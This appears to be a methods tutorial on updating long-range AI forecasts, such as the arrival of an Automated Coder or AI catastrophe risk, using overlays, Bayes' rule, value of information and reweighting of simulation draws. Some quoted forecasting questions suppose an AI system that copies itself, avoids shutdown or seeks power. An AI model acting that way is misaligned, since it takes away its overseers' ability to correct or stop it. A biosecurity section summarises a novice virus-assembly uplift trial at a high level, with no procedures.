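# Updating long-range AI forecasts with recent signals without re-estimating the model

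## Slow forecasts, fast signals and what an overlay changes

A long-range AI forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a distant milestone, or of how likely it is to cause an outcome such as a catastrophe. Research groups produce these forecasts with simulation models or large surveys of experts, and update them a few times a year at most. Evidence about AI arrives much faster. Developers publish benchmark scores on the day they release a system, markets reprice AI companies every trading day, and experts change their minds in public between surveys. Anyone who uses the forecast between updates either keeps an out-of-date number or adjusts it.

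The *base forecast* is the long-range forecast as the full model or study last produced it. A *signal* is data that arrives more often than forecasters rebuild the base forecast. An *overlay* is an adjustment to the base forecast's output that doesn't change the underlying model's structure or parameters. Most techniques for making overlays come from economics and statistics, where people had to reconcile infrequent figures with more frequent ones long before AI forecasters did.

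### The parts of a long-range forecast

A prominent example is the simulation described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The model's main near-term milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

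The model starts from inputs, which are projections of how much computing power ("compute") and how many human staff the leading AI company will have in each future year. Its structure is a set of equations that turn those inputs into AI progress. The central quantity is effective compute, E(t): the training compute a developer would need, using today's methods, to match the best AI of time t. It equals actual training compute times software efficiency, or E(t) = C(t) × S(t). As E rises, AI systems can do a larger share of coding tasks. Human and AI coding labor, compute for experiments, and skill at choosing experiments (the authors call it research taste) combine into research effort R(t), and software efficiency then grows according to

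dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R(t).

The larger β is, the more research each further gain in efficiency requires. Better software raises E, and higher E automates more coding, so the equations form a loop. The model divides the result into three stages: the automation of coding, the automation of research taste, and a last stage in which AI systems improve themselves without human researchers.

The equations contain parameters, which are constants whose values someone has to supply. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organization that measures AI capabilities, counts 33 of them. Some rest on data, and the authors describe the others as intuitive guesses. Several concern METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. One parameter sets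 whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and according to METR, changing it alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Since nobody knows the right values, each author states a range for every parameter. A computer picks a value from each range, runs the equations forward and records when the Automated Coder arrives. Each simulated future is called a *draw*, and the forecast distribution consists of many draws. "70% by January 2030" means that the milestone comes before that date in 70% of draws.

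A forecaster's own estimate can differ from the model's output. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was mid 2032, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found and because it left out possible shortages of training data. The AI Futures Project published both figures, so anyone who later adjusts the forecast has to say which one is the base.

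Rerunning a model of this kind takes little effort, and the group's website lets any visitor change the parameters and see a new result. It takes longer to settle what the values should be, revise the equations, check the code and document the changes. In April 2026 the group planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but the second-quarter update appeared on August 16. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) attribute the delay to other publications and to the time they needed to implement and document changes to the model.

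### Four ways to change a forecast

People tend to use "updating" for four things that forecasters do, and a small example from economics helps distinguish them. *Forecasting, updating datasets, and the “news”*, a tutorial for the Python statistics library statsmodels, fits a simple model to US inflation. Each quarter, the gap between inflation and its long-run average is a fixed fraction φ of the previous quarter's gap, plus a random shock. Fitted to data up to mid-2008, the model has φ = 0.675 and forecasts third-quarter inflation 3.08 percentage points above average. Then oil prices swung in the financial crisis, and inflation came in 7.12 points below average.

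One response is to enter the new figure into the model and keep φ fixed at 0.675. The observed value minus the expected value, −10.21 points, is the "news". The forecast for each later quarter changes by the news times a weight, which here is a power of φ: 0.675 for the next quarter, 0.456 for the one after and 0.308 for the third. The forecast for the second quarter of 2009 therefore falls by 3.14 points, from 0.95 above average to 2.19 below.

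An analyst might instead adjust the output by subtracting something from the model's forecast for the oil price, which the model leaves out. Or she might refit the parameters by estimating φ again with the bad quarter included, or change the structure by adding oil prices to the equations. Each of these gives a new forecast, and an outsider cannot tell from the new number alone which she did.

Only adjusting the model's output is an overlay. Refitting the parameters or changing the structure is *re-estimation*, which an overlay is meant to postpone. Feeding new data to a fixed model also avoids re-estimation, and it is usually better than an overlay when the model accepts the data, because the weights then come from the model rather than from someone's judgment. The AI Futures Model leaves little room for this, since a new time-horizon measurement mostly enters the model when an author decides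 that it changes a parameter, such as the current doubling time. For a forecast like this one, the practical choice is between an overlay and re-estimation.

Published revisions often mix the four. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added results for three newly tested AI models, switched to a new version of METR's measurements, and shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, impressed by one of the new models, also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. His median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The update gives only the total change for each person, so a reader cannot work out how far the new measurements alone would have moved either forecast.

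They had been more explicit in December 2025, when they compared the new model with the one behind *AI 2027*. On Lifland's median parameters, a closely related coding milestone had moved about five years later. About 0.6 years of that delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The rest came from other parameter changes, lower projections of compute and staff, and above all different equations for how AI speeds up AI research. An overlay on the old model could have captured the 0.6 years, but not most of the rest, because that came from the forecasters finding faults in their own reasoning rather than from new signals.

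Existing overlays on AI forecasts are mostly informal. Lifland's shift from late 2030 to mid 2032 is one example. Kokotajlo made a smaller adjustment in August 2026, when he moved the model's date for the Automated Coder a month earlier because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*.

### Nowcasting

Central banks have long faced a version of this problem. They set policy for the economy as it is now, but statistical offices publish gross domestic product (GDP) only once a quarter, with a delay, and then revise it. Monthly figures for employment, industrial production, prices and business confidence are available in the meantime. A *nowcast* is an estimate of the current value of a quantity that people measure late or imperfectly, such as this quarter's growth. Central bank staff traditionally made nowcasts by combining judgment with "bridge equations", small formulas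 that connect one or a few monthly series to quarterly GDP.

In *Nowcasting* (2007; journal version 2008), Giannone, Reichlin and Small scaled the idea up to about 200 monthly US series. Because these series are published on different days, the most recent months always have some entries missing, which they call a "jagged edge". Their method condenses all the series into two common factors, gives missing entries no weight, and produces a new nowcast after each release. In an earlier working paper, they had measured each release's contribution by its news, in the same sense as in the inflation example. Timing mattered a great deal. A Philadelphia business survey had a large effect because it came out early, whereas industrial production added almost nothing by the time it appeared.

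Their test on 1995–2004 suggests that the method may not carry over to distant outcomes. The model beat a naive forecast of constant growth only from the second month of the quarter, once the first employment figures for that quarter were in. Beyond the current quarter, neither the model nor a panel of professional forecasters beat the naive forecast. This can happen because growth and inflation tend to drift back to their averages, so news about them fades. In the inflation model, the weight on a piece of news after three years is φ to the twelfth power, or less than 1%.

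AI capability differs in one way that favors overlays. In the AI Futures Model, effective compute accumulates and early gains speed up later research, so a surprise today can shift a date several years away. But the surprise can only do this through something the model contains. A *bridge variable* is a quantity that the model predicts for the near term and that also drives its long-range result. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, is a good example. The August 2026 version of the model uses today's uplift and its rate of increase to calculate how capable an Automated Coder must be. The model's draws therefore differ in both near-term uplift and the milestone's arrival date, so a new measurement of uplift is also evidence about that date. A poll on public worry about AI might arrive just as quickly, but no equation in the model connects it to coding.

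### What to record with a base forecast

Someone who adjusts a forecast six months after its publication needs more than the headline probability. The forecasters should save five things with it.

- The *information date*, up to which they used evidence. Any earlier signal is probably in the base forecast already, and adding it again counts it twice. One forecast can have several such dates. The August 2026 update drew on a staff survey that Anthropic ran in April, while its projections of compute and labor dated from the previous December.
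- The draws themselves, each with its parameter values, its path over time and its outcome. Percentiles for each quantity lose the connections between quantities. In the December 2025 model, 17% of draws had a feedback loop from improving research taste at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model. Among the draws in which coding automation came in 2027, the share was 35%. Nobody could recover that second figure from a summary table.
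- The predicted path of each bridge variable, in the units in which someone will later measure it. METR's version 1.1 time horizons rise faster than its version 1.0 series, so a forecast made in the old units and checked against the new ones would show a surprise that came partly from the change of ruler.
- The exact definition of the outcome. For the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project specified that AI systems using 5% of the company's compute, with no human coders, must be as productive as its present human coders would be with no AI. The group's earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, sounds much the same but demands far more: the productivity of a company whose coders all match its best one, work 30 times faster and are 30 times as numerous.
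- What the forecast is conditional on. Since August 2026 the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. News that a government will slow it down should leave such a forecast where it is, however much it changes the date at which the milestone will really arrive. In earlier editions the authors had not settled this among themselves, and some of them were forecasting one thing and some the other.

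### A running example: 70, 20 and 10

The same August 2026 update supplies a base forecast simple enough to adjust by hand. With Brendan Halstead's parameters the model gave about 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. (Halstead thought this overconfident and lowered both figures for his own forecast.) Rounding "nearly 90%" up to 90% leaves three periods:

| When the Automated Coder arrives | Probability |
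|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% |
| From January 2030 to the end of 2034 | 20% |
| In 2035 or later, or never | 10% |

The forecast uses information up to mid-August 2026, apart from the older compute and labor projections noted above, and is conditional on development at full technical speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) no longer hold this view. On November 10, 2026, they wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The two updates were less than three months apart, which is the sort of interval an overlay has to cover.

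Three periods are enough to calculate most overlays on paper, but they are coarse. The top row includes both early 2027 and late 2029, so a signal that moved the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to early 2027 would leave the table unchanged and show up only in the stored draws.

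## Choosing signals that bear on the distant outcome

A signal, however dramatic, can change the 70/20/10 forecast only if it is more likely in some of the three futures than in others.

### Likelihood ratios

Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers at a leading AI company report in an early 2027 survey that AI makes them at least three times as productive. To use this result, a forecaster has to estimate how probable it was under each of the three futures. If she has the stored draws, she can take those in which the Automated Coder arrives before 2030 and calculate the share in which coding uplift has reached three by early 2027, then do the same for the other two periods. Without the draws, she has to judge the three probabilities herself.

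Say she arrives at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Statisticians call these figures likelihoods. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies each base probability by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to 100%:

| When the Automated Coder arrives | Base | Likelihood of the report | Product | After the report | If no such report comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.350 | 77% | 64% |
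| From January 2030 to the end of 2034 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.080 | 18% | 22% |
| In 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 5% | 14% |

The products add up to 0.455, which is the overall chance of the report. The last column uses the probabilities of no report, which are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. The forecast would be 77% with the report (a 45.5% chance) and 64% without it (a 54.5% chance), for a weighted average of 70%. This average must match the current forecast, because a forecaster who expects to be more confident next month should be more confident now.

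Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so halving all three would leave the result unchanged. The report is twice as probable if the milestone comes before 2030 as if it comes after 2034, so the *likelihood ratio* between those futures is 2, and the odds between them go from 7:1 to 14:1. Most single signals have modest ratios like this one. To raise the probability of the first period from 70% to 90%, a signal would have to be almost four times as probable if the milestone comes before 2030 as if it doesn't.

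Now suppose a company releases a model that beats every earlier one at coding, and newspapers around the world cover it. If the chance of this was 95% in all three futures, the forecast stays at 70/20/10. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, found a real example in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey was about whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. Both groups thought AI outscoring humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would give them little information, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

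The absence of an expected event can be very informative, though. For example, a coding milestone for 2027 might have a probability of 0.99 if the Automated Coder comes before 2030, 0.95 if it comes in the five years after that, and 0.8 otherwise. If AI reaches the milestone, the forecast barely moves, to 72/20/8. If AI misses it, the forecast becomes 19/27/54. A list of signals should therefore include events that the base forecast treats as nearly certain, with the dates by which they should have happened.

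### Value of information

Nobody can follow every possible signal, so it helps to rank them before they arrive. *Value of information* (VOI) does this by combining how far each answer would move a forecast with how likely that answer is. FRI's version uses four probabilities: P(U), the current chance of the distant outcome U; P(c), the chance that the nearer event c happens; and P(U|c) and P(U|not c), the chances of U if c does and doesn't happen. The formula is

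VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when p equals q, so an event that would not change the forecast has no value, however likely it is.

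The raw result is hard to interpret, and it is always small for someone who is already nearly sure about U. FRI therefore divides it by the most that any question could be worth to that person, which is the value of learning U itself:

maximum = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), with q = P(U).

The result is the share of a person's uncertainty about U that she can expect the answer to remove. On whether the Automated Coder arrives before 2030, the invented survey of engineers scores 1.6% of the maximum. This matters when reading FRI's results, because a signal can move a forecast by six or seven percentage points and still leave over 98% of the uncertainty.

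If c overlaps with U by definition, it scores well on the formula without providing useful information. The essay *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* therefore excludes any c that shares its measurement criteria with U. The essay also includes code for the calculation.

VOI is also a poor guide to rare events. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance may have a VOI close to zero and still require a huge update if it happens. FRI suggests looking for such "red and green flags" separately, and a forecaster can keep a few on her list with very little effort.

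### Which questions forecasters find informative

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest attempt to find high-value signals about AI risk. Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The distant outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. Each interviewee named events that were at least 10% likely by some nearer date and would greatly change their estimate of that risk. The result was a "conditional tree", a chain of events with a probability for the distant outcome at each branch. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

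Staff turned the interviews into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used those answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each question that remained. They ultimately rated 13 questions from the interviews and, for comparison, ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

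| Question | Source | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems lock many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
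| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The comparison was a little unfair to the platforms, because people who write popular platform questions are usually interested in the event itself and aren't trying to predict something else.

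With only eight raters, the ranking of individual questions means very little. The 3.55% comes mostly from one person, who gave a 0.5% chance to AI locking people out of their affairs but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. In the formula, those numbers give 25% of the maximum. The other seven raters average about 0.5%. The top score of 6.34% also depends on one strong opinion. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no two questions differed significantly. The advantage of interview questions as a group is more reliable, since it would still be several-fold without the answer that produced the 25%.

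The raters also found the task difficult. Many at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1%, for example, can't also believe that an event is 10% likely and would raise the risk to 5%, because that path alone contributes 0.5%. The survey software caught these errors and prompted raters to revise their answers, but it could not check whether coherent answers were accurate. McCaslin and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts are.

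In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk for every combination of answers to four top questions. The group's estimate of the risk was 10.7 times as high if all four events happened. Multiplying the average increases they had given for each event separately would make it about 1,400 times as high. Some of that gap comes from different ways of averaging, but much of it is probably because the events overlap, and combining overlapping signals as if they were independent counts the same evidence twice. The starting estimate was also unstable. The average risk had risen from 0.25% to 0.94% since the main survey because two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates. The researchers could not say whether recent events or the exercise itself had changed those two people's minds.

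The list is hard to use for an overlay in practice because most of the best questions describe disasters or near-disasters, which nobody can check every month. Revenue from deep learning is an exception. Eleven experts who were worried about AI risk also rated some of the questions, and expected to learn far more from those due in 2050 to 2070 (5.9% of the maximum on average) than from those due by 2030 (0.63%).

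### What near-term signals can settle between people who disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", a joint project between people with opposing views. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, read background material, debated, and looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. The two groups ended up almost as far apart as they had started, with the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 falling from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' rising from 0.10% to 0.12%.

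One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a discovery would worry the skeptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. Several years of progress without one would reassure the other side. But the participants' answers implied that a top question like this would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

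Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did little to distinguish the two groups' views, because their likelihood ratios were close to 1. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group, so further progress was about equally likely on either view. They disagreed about what would come afterwards: how often AI systems would develop goals that threatened humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics 2450, a disagreement that benchmark scores from 2027 can do little to settle.

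FRI hopes others will find better questions, but explains why there may be a limit to how much better they can get. If one likely event could bring the two sides together, they would already take it into account and disagree less today. A forecaster who applies an overlay to a catastrophe estimate should therefore expect most near-term signals to move it very little. A forecast of when a capability milestone will arrive is easier to update, because near-term progress is part of the path to it.

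It isn't always obvious whether a signal should raise or lower a forecast of risk. A serious AI accident suggests that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten governments into acting. The experts in the conditional-trees study thought that AI locking people out of their affairs would make extinction 1.9 times as likely. In the adversarial collaboration, a largely overlapping group said that accidents that killed many people or caused great damage would lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute said the difference might be due to the wording of the questions or the small number of experts, since only four to six had answered each question. A forecaster who waits until after an accident to decide whether it should raise or lower the forecast can use it to support either conclusion.

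### Conditional forecasts agreed in advance

She can avoid this by choosing the update before the signal arrives. She writes down what the forecast would be if X happened and what it would be if X didn't, then uses the one that applies once she knows the result. The last two columns of the table for the engineers' survey are conditional forecasts of this kind. Writing down a conditional forecast also commits her to a likelihood ratio, even if she never calculates one.

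In the pilot survey on AI research acceleration, for example, the experts' median chance of a threefold acceleration was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the experts' median would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' would be 18%. If we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, they imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 for the experts and 2.5 for the superforecasters. The signal would bring the two groups much closer, almost entirely because the superforecasters would move, so an overlay for it depends heavily on whose forecast is the base. Medians from groups of eight and ten are fragile, and METR describes the results as only suggestive.

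In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presented conditional forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change it. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

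Most participants thought AI wouldn't do this until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025. The condition had come true within months of the survey, so on a literal reading, anyone using the experts' forecast should have replaced 0.3% with 1.5%.

The same study contains reasons for caution. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That is lower than the figure for passing a written test, even though making the virus is much closer to causing an epidemic. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The right estimate to look up therefore depends on which safeguards are in place as well as which condition came true.

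### When the condition is only a proxy

The virology test is a proxy for epidemic risk. The experts cared about it because they thought an AI that could answer such questions might help people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that link directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

In a trial from June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants received no instructions for the experiments and had to work out which materials to order. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human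 cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759). Participants got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference was close to significant (P = 0.059). For assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

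So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a real benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one, and it doesn't apply to later models. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that it covers only novices doing standard procedures and that it might underestimate AI's real-world benefit, since many participants may be slow to learn to use the models well. For instance, about 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped them work out what had gone wrong.

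A small calculation shows how the trial should affect the 1.5%. An expert might think it 60% likely that an AI which passes the virology test can also coach novices through real laboratory work. If it can, she puts the risk of an epidemic at 2.3%, and if it can't, at the old 0.3%. Her forecast for "AI passes the test" is then 0.6 × 2.3% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 1.5%. (All the numbers except the 0.3% and 1.5% are invented.) If she thinks a result like the trial's is three times as likely when AI can't coach novices as when it can, her 60% falls to 33% and her risk to about 1%. The 1.5% was a reasonable answer to the question she had been asked, but it averaged over both possibilities, and the trial gave her some evidence about which was true.

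A conditional forecast based on a proxy therefore stays valid only until someone measures what the proxy stands for, so it helps to ask about that directly from the start. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* ties its estimate to what people can do with AI. If AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also produced significant results in a study of how an attack might be carried out, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Under that forecast, o3's test score would not have been a reason to raise the estimate.

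However, measurements closer to the harm are slower and more expensive. The METR essay puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test. The trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models during it. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each new model. In an overlay, the benchmark would remain the fast signal, and each trial would reset how much a given score should count.

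### Whether people update as they said they would

A conditional forecast is only useful if it predicts what the same person would believe after seeing the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this by surveying their participants again once the conditional-trees questions start to resolve in 2030. The laboratory trial allowed an earlier test. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Participants predicted the trial's outcome, estimated the risk that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028, and said how different trial results would change that estimate.

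The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure, and 12% of the internet group. The virologists overestimated the most. Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A fall makes sense, since AI had helped less than most of them expected. But Parry and colleagues report group medians rather than each person's promised and actual changes, so readers can't tell whether individuals did what they had said they would.

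Their first survey happens to provide a tougher test, because it took place after o3 had matched the virologists. According to the earlier FRI study, that result should have raised the risk to about 1.5%, but the median forecast was still 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and the definition of an outbreak was slightly wider because it included $1 trillion in damage as an alternative to 100,000 deaths, though this should have made the forecast higher. Some respondents may not have known about the test result, and others may have thought that new safeguards had offset it. People may also overstate how much a hypothetical event would change their forecasts. One comparison between two samples can't separate these explanations, but it is a good reason not to apply a fivefold update automatically.

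Parry and colleagues also collected conditional forecasts for a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. After seeing the 2025 results, the respondents expected the AI group's success rate to be 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, so either result would surprise them. These figures are a better basis for an overlay than the 1.5%, because they depend on what people can do in a laboratory. A cautious user would still apply only part of the change at first and ask the forecasters again once the new results were out.

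## Reweighting stored simulations to match new information

The invented survey of engineers changed the 70/20/10 forecast through one likelihood for each period. A forecaster who has saved the draws can be more precise, because each draw contains its own value for coding uplift and its own dates for everything that follows. She keeps the simulated futures as they are and changes how much each one counts. This is *reweighting*, and it takes five steps:

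1. Take the stored draws, which normally start with equal weights.
2. Write down what the new information implies about a bridge variable, such as coding uplift.
3. Give each draw a new weight that depends on its value of that variable, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%.
4. Add up the weights of the draws in which the distant outcome happens.
5. Check how unequal the weights have become.

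The calculation in step 3 depends on whether the new information is a measurement, a new set of probabilities, or a target for an average.

### Weights from a measurement

The ten draws here are invented and stand in for the thousands that a real model produces. As in the running example, the Automated Coder arrives before 2030 in seven draws, from 2030 to 2034 in two, and later in one. The last column is for a more advanced milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

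| Draw | Coding uplift, early 2027 | Automated Coder | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 2 | 5 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 3 | 4 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 4 | 4 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 5 | 3 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 6 | 3 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 9 | 2 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2041 | 2050 |

Suppose a study in early 2027 measures coding uplift at 2.5, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a draw with uplift u, the likelihood of this measurement is proportional to

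exp(−(2.5 − u)²/2).

That gives 1 for a draw with an uplift of 2.5, 0.32 for an uplift of 4, and 0.002 for an uplift of 6. Under Bayes' rule, each draw's new weight is its old weight times its likelihood, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The seven draws in which the Automated Coder arrives before 2030 now have 58% of the weight instead of 70%. The chance of TED-AI by the end of 2031 falls from 60% to 41%. The forecaster didn't need a separate view on TED-AI to update that chance, because the draws already connect TED-AI's arrival to coding uplift.

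Draw 1 now counts for almost nothing, so the ten draws carry less information than they did before. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²),

where the w's are the new weights and add up to 1. If all N weights are equal, the result is N, and if one draw has all the weight, it is 1. Here it is 7.2. With the same pattern of weights, 10,000 draws would be worth 7,200.

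A low effective sample size makes the new percentages noisy, because they depend on only a handful of draws. Running the model more times with the same settings fixes that. But a low effective sample size also means that the new information was unlikely under the model, and extra draws don't change that. A later section covers what to do when the effective sample size is very low.

### New probabilities for a set of periods

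Sometimes a forecaster changes her mind about when something will happen without having a measurement she could assign a likelihood to. If she can give new probabilities for a set of periods that don't overlap and cover every possibility, she multiplies each draw's weight by

new probability of its period / old probability of its period.

Philosophers call this *Jeffrey's rule*, after Richard Jeffrey. For any outcome A and periods E₁, E₂ and so on, it amounts to

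P_new(A) = P_old(A|E₁) × P_new(E₁) + P_old(A|E₂) × P_new(E₂) + …

Halstead did something very similar in August 2026. He lowered the model's 70% to 60% and its nearly 90% to 80%, then reweighted all the simulated futures to match his new distribution for the Automated Coder and read off when TED-AI would arrive. The bridge variable was the date of the Automated Coder.

On the three periods of the running example, his change looks like this:

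| When the Automated Coder arrives | Old | New | Weight on each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| From January 2030 to the end of 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| In 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 20% | 2 |

In the ten invented draws, these weights lower the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2031 from 60% to 51%. The effective sample size is about 90% of the draws, so the adjustment loses very little precision. If he had moved to 20/30/50, the weights would have been 0.29, 1.5 and 5, and the effective sample size would have been about 33%. Half of the total weight would then fall on the 10% of draws in which the Automated Coder arrives in 2035 or later, or never.

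Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, suggest another way to judge the size of a change. Suppose someone gives even odds to the old and new forecasts, and the new one is correct. Once she learns when the Automated Coder arrived, her expected confidence in the new forecast, averaged in log odds, is about 51% for Halstead's change and 66% for the move to 20/30/50. The arrival date will therefore be very weak evidence about whether Halstead was right to adjust.

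Halstead's change expressed his judgment about the model's limits, and no single new signal caused it. He thought the compute projections were outdated and too low, and unpublished results suggested that AI was already close to human experts in research taste. Both were reasons to expect the Automated Coder sooner. But he also thought that problems with AI systems' alignment and reasoning might slow the growth of coding uplift, and that unknown errors in the model should push the date later. The 60% and 80% reflect his overall judgment of these considerations.

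Bayes' rule treats new information as an outcome the model could have produced, with a probability in each draw. West (2021), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, argues that this is usually the wrong way to treat a number imposed from outside, such as a figure from another model or a "what if" value. Such a number was not drawn from the forecast distribution, so there is no likelihood to calculate. West instead treats the problem as a decision about which new distribution the forecaster should adopt, given that she wants it to match the number.

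### Entropic tilting

One answer is to choose the distribution that matches the number and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. This method is called *entropic tilting*. Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002) brought it into economic forecasting in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*, as a way to impose conditions on simulated forecasts without refitting the model for each condition.

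Let gᵢ be the value of the bridge variable in draw i, and m the average that the forecaster wants it to have. Starting from N equally weighted draws, she chooses the weights that minimize

w₁ log(N w₁) + w₂ log(N w₂) + … + w_N log(N w_N),

subject to two conditions: the weights add up to 1, and the weighted average of the g's is m. The quantity she minimizes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the equal ones, the same measure of distance that FRI uses to calculate value of information.

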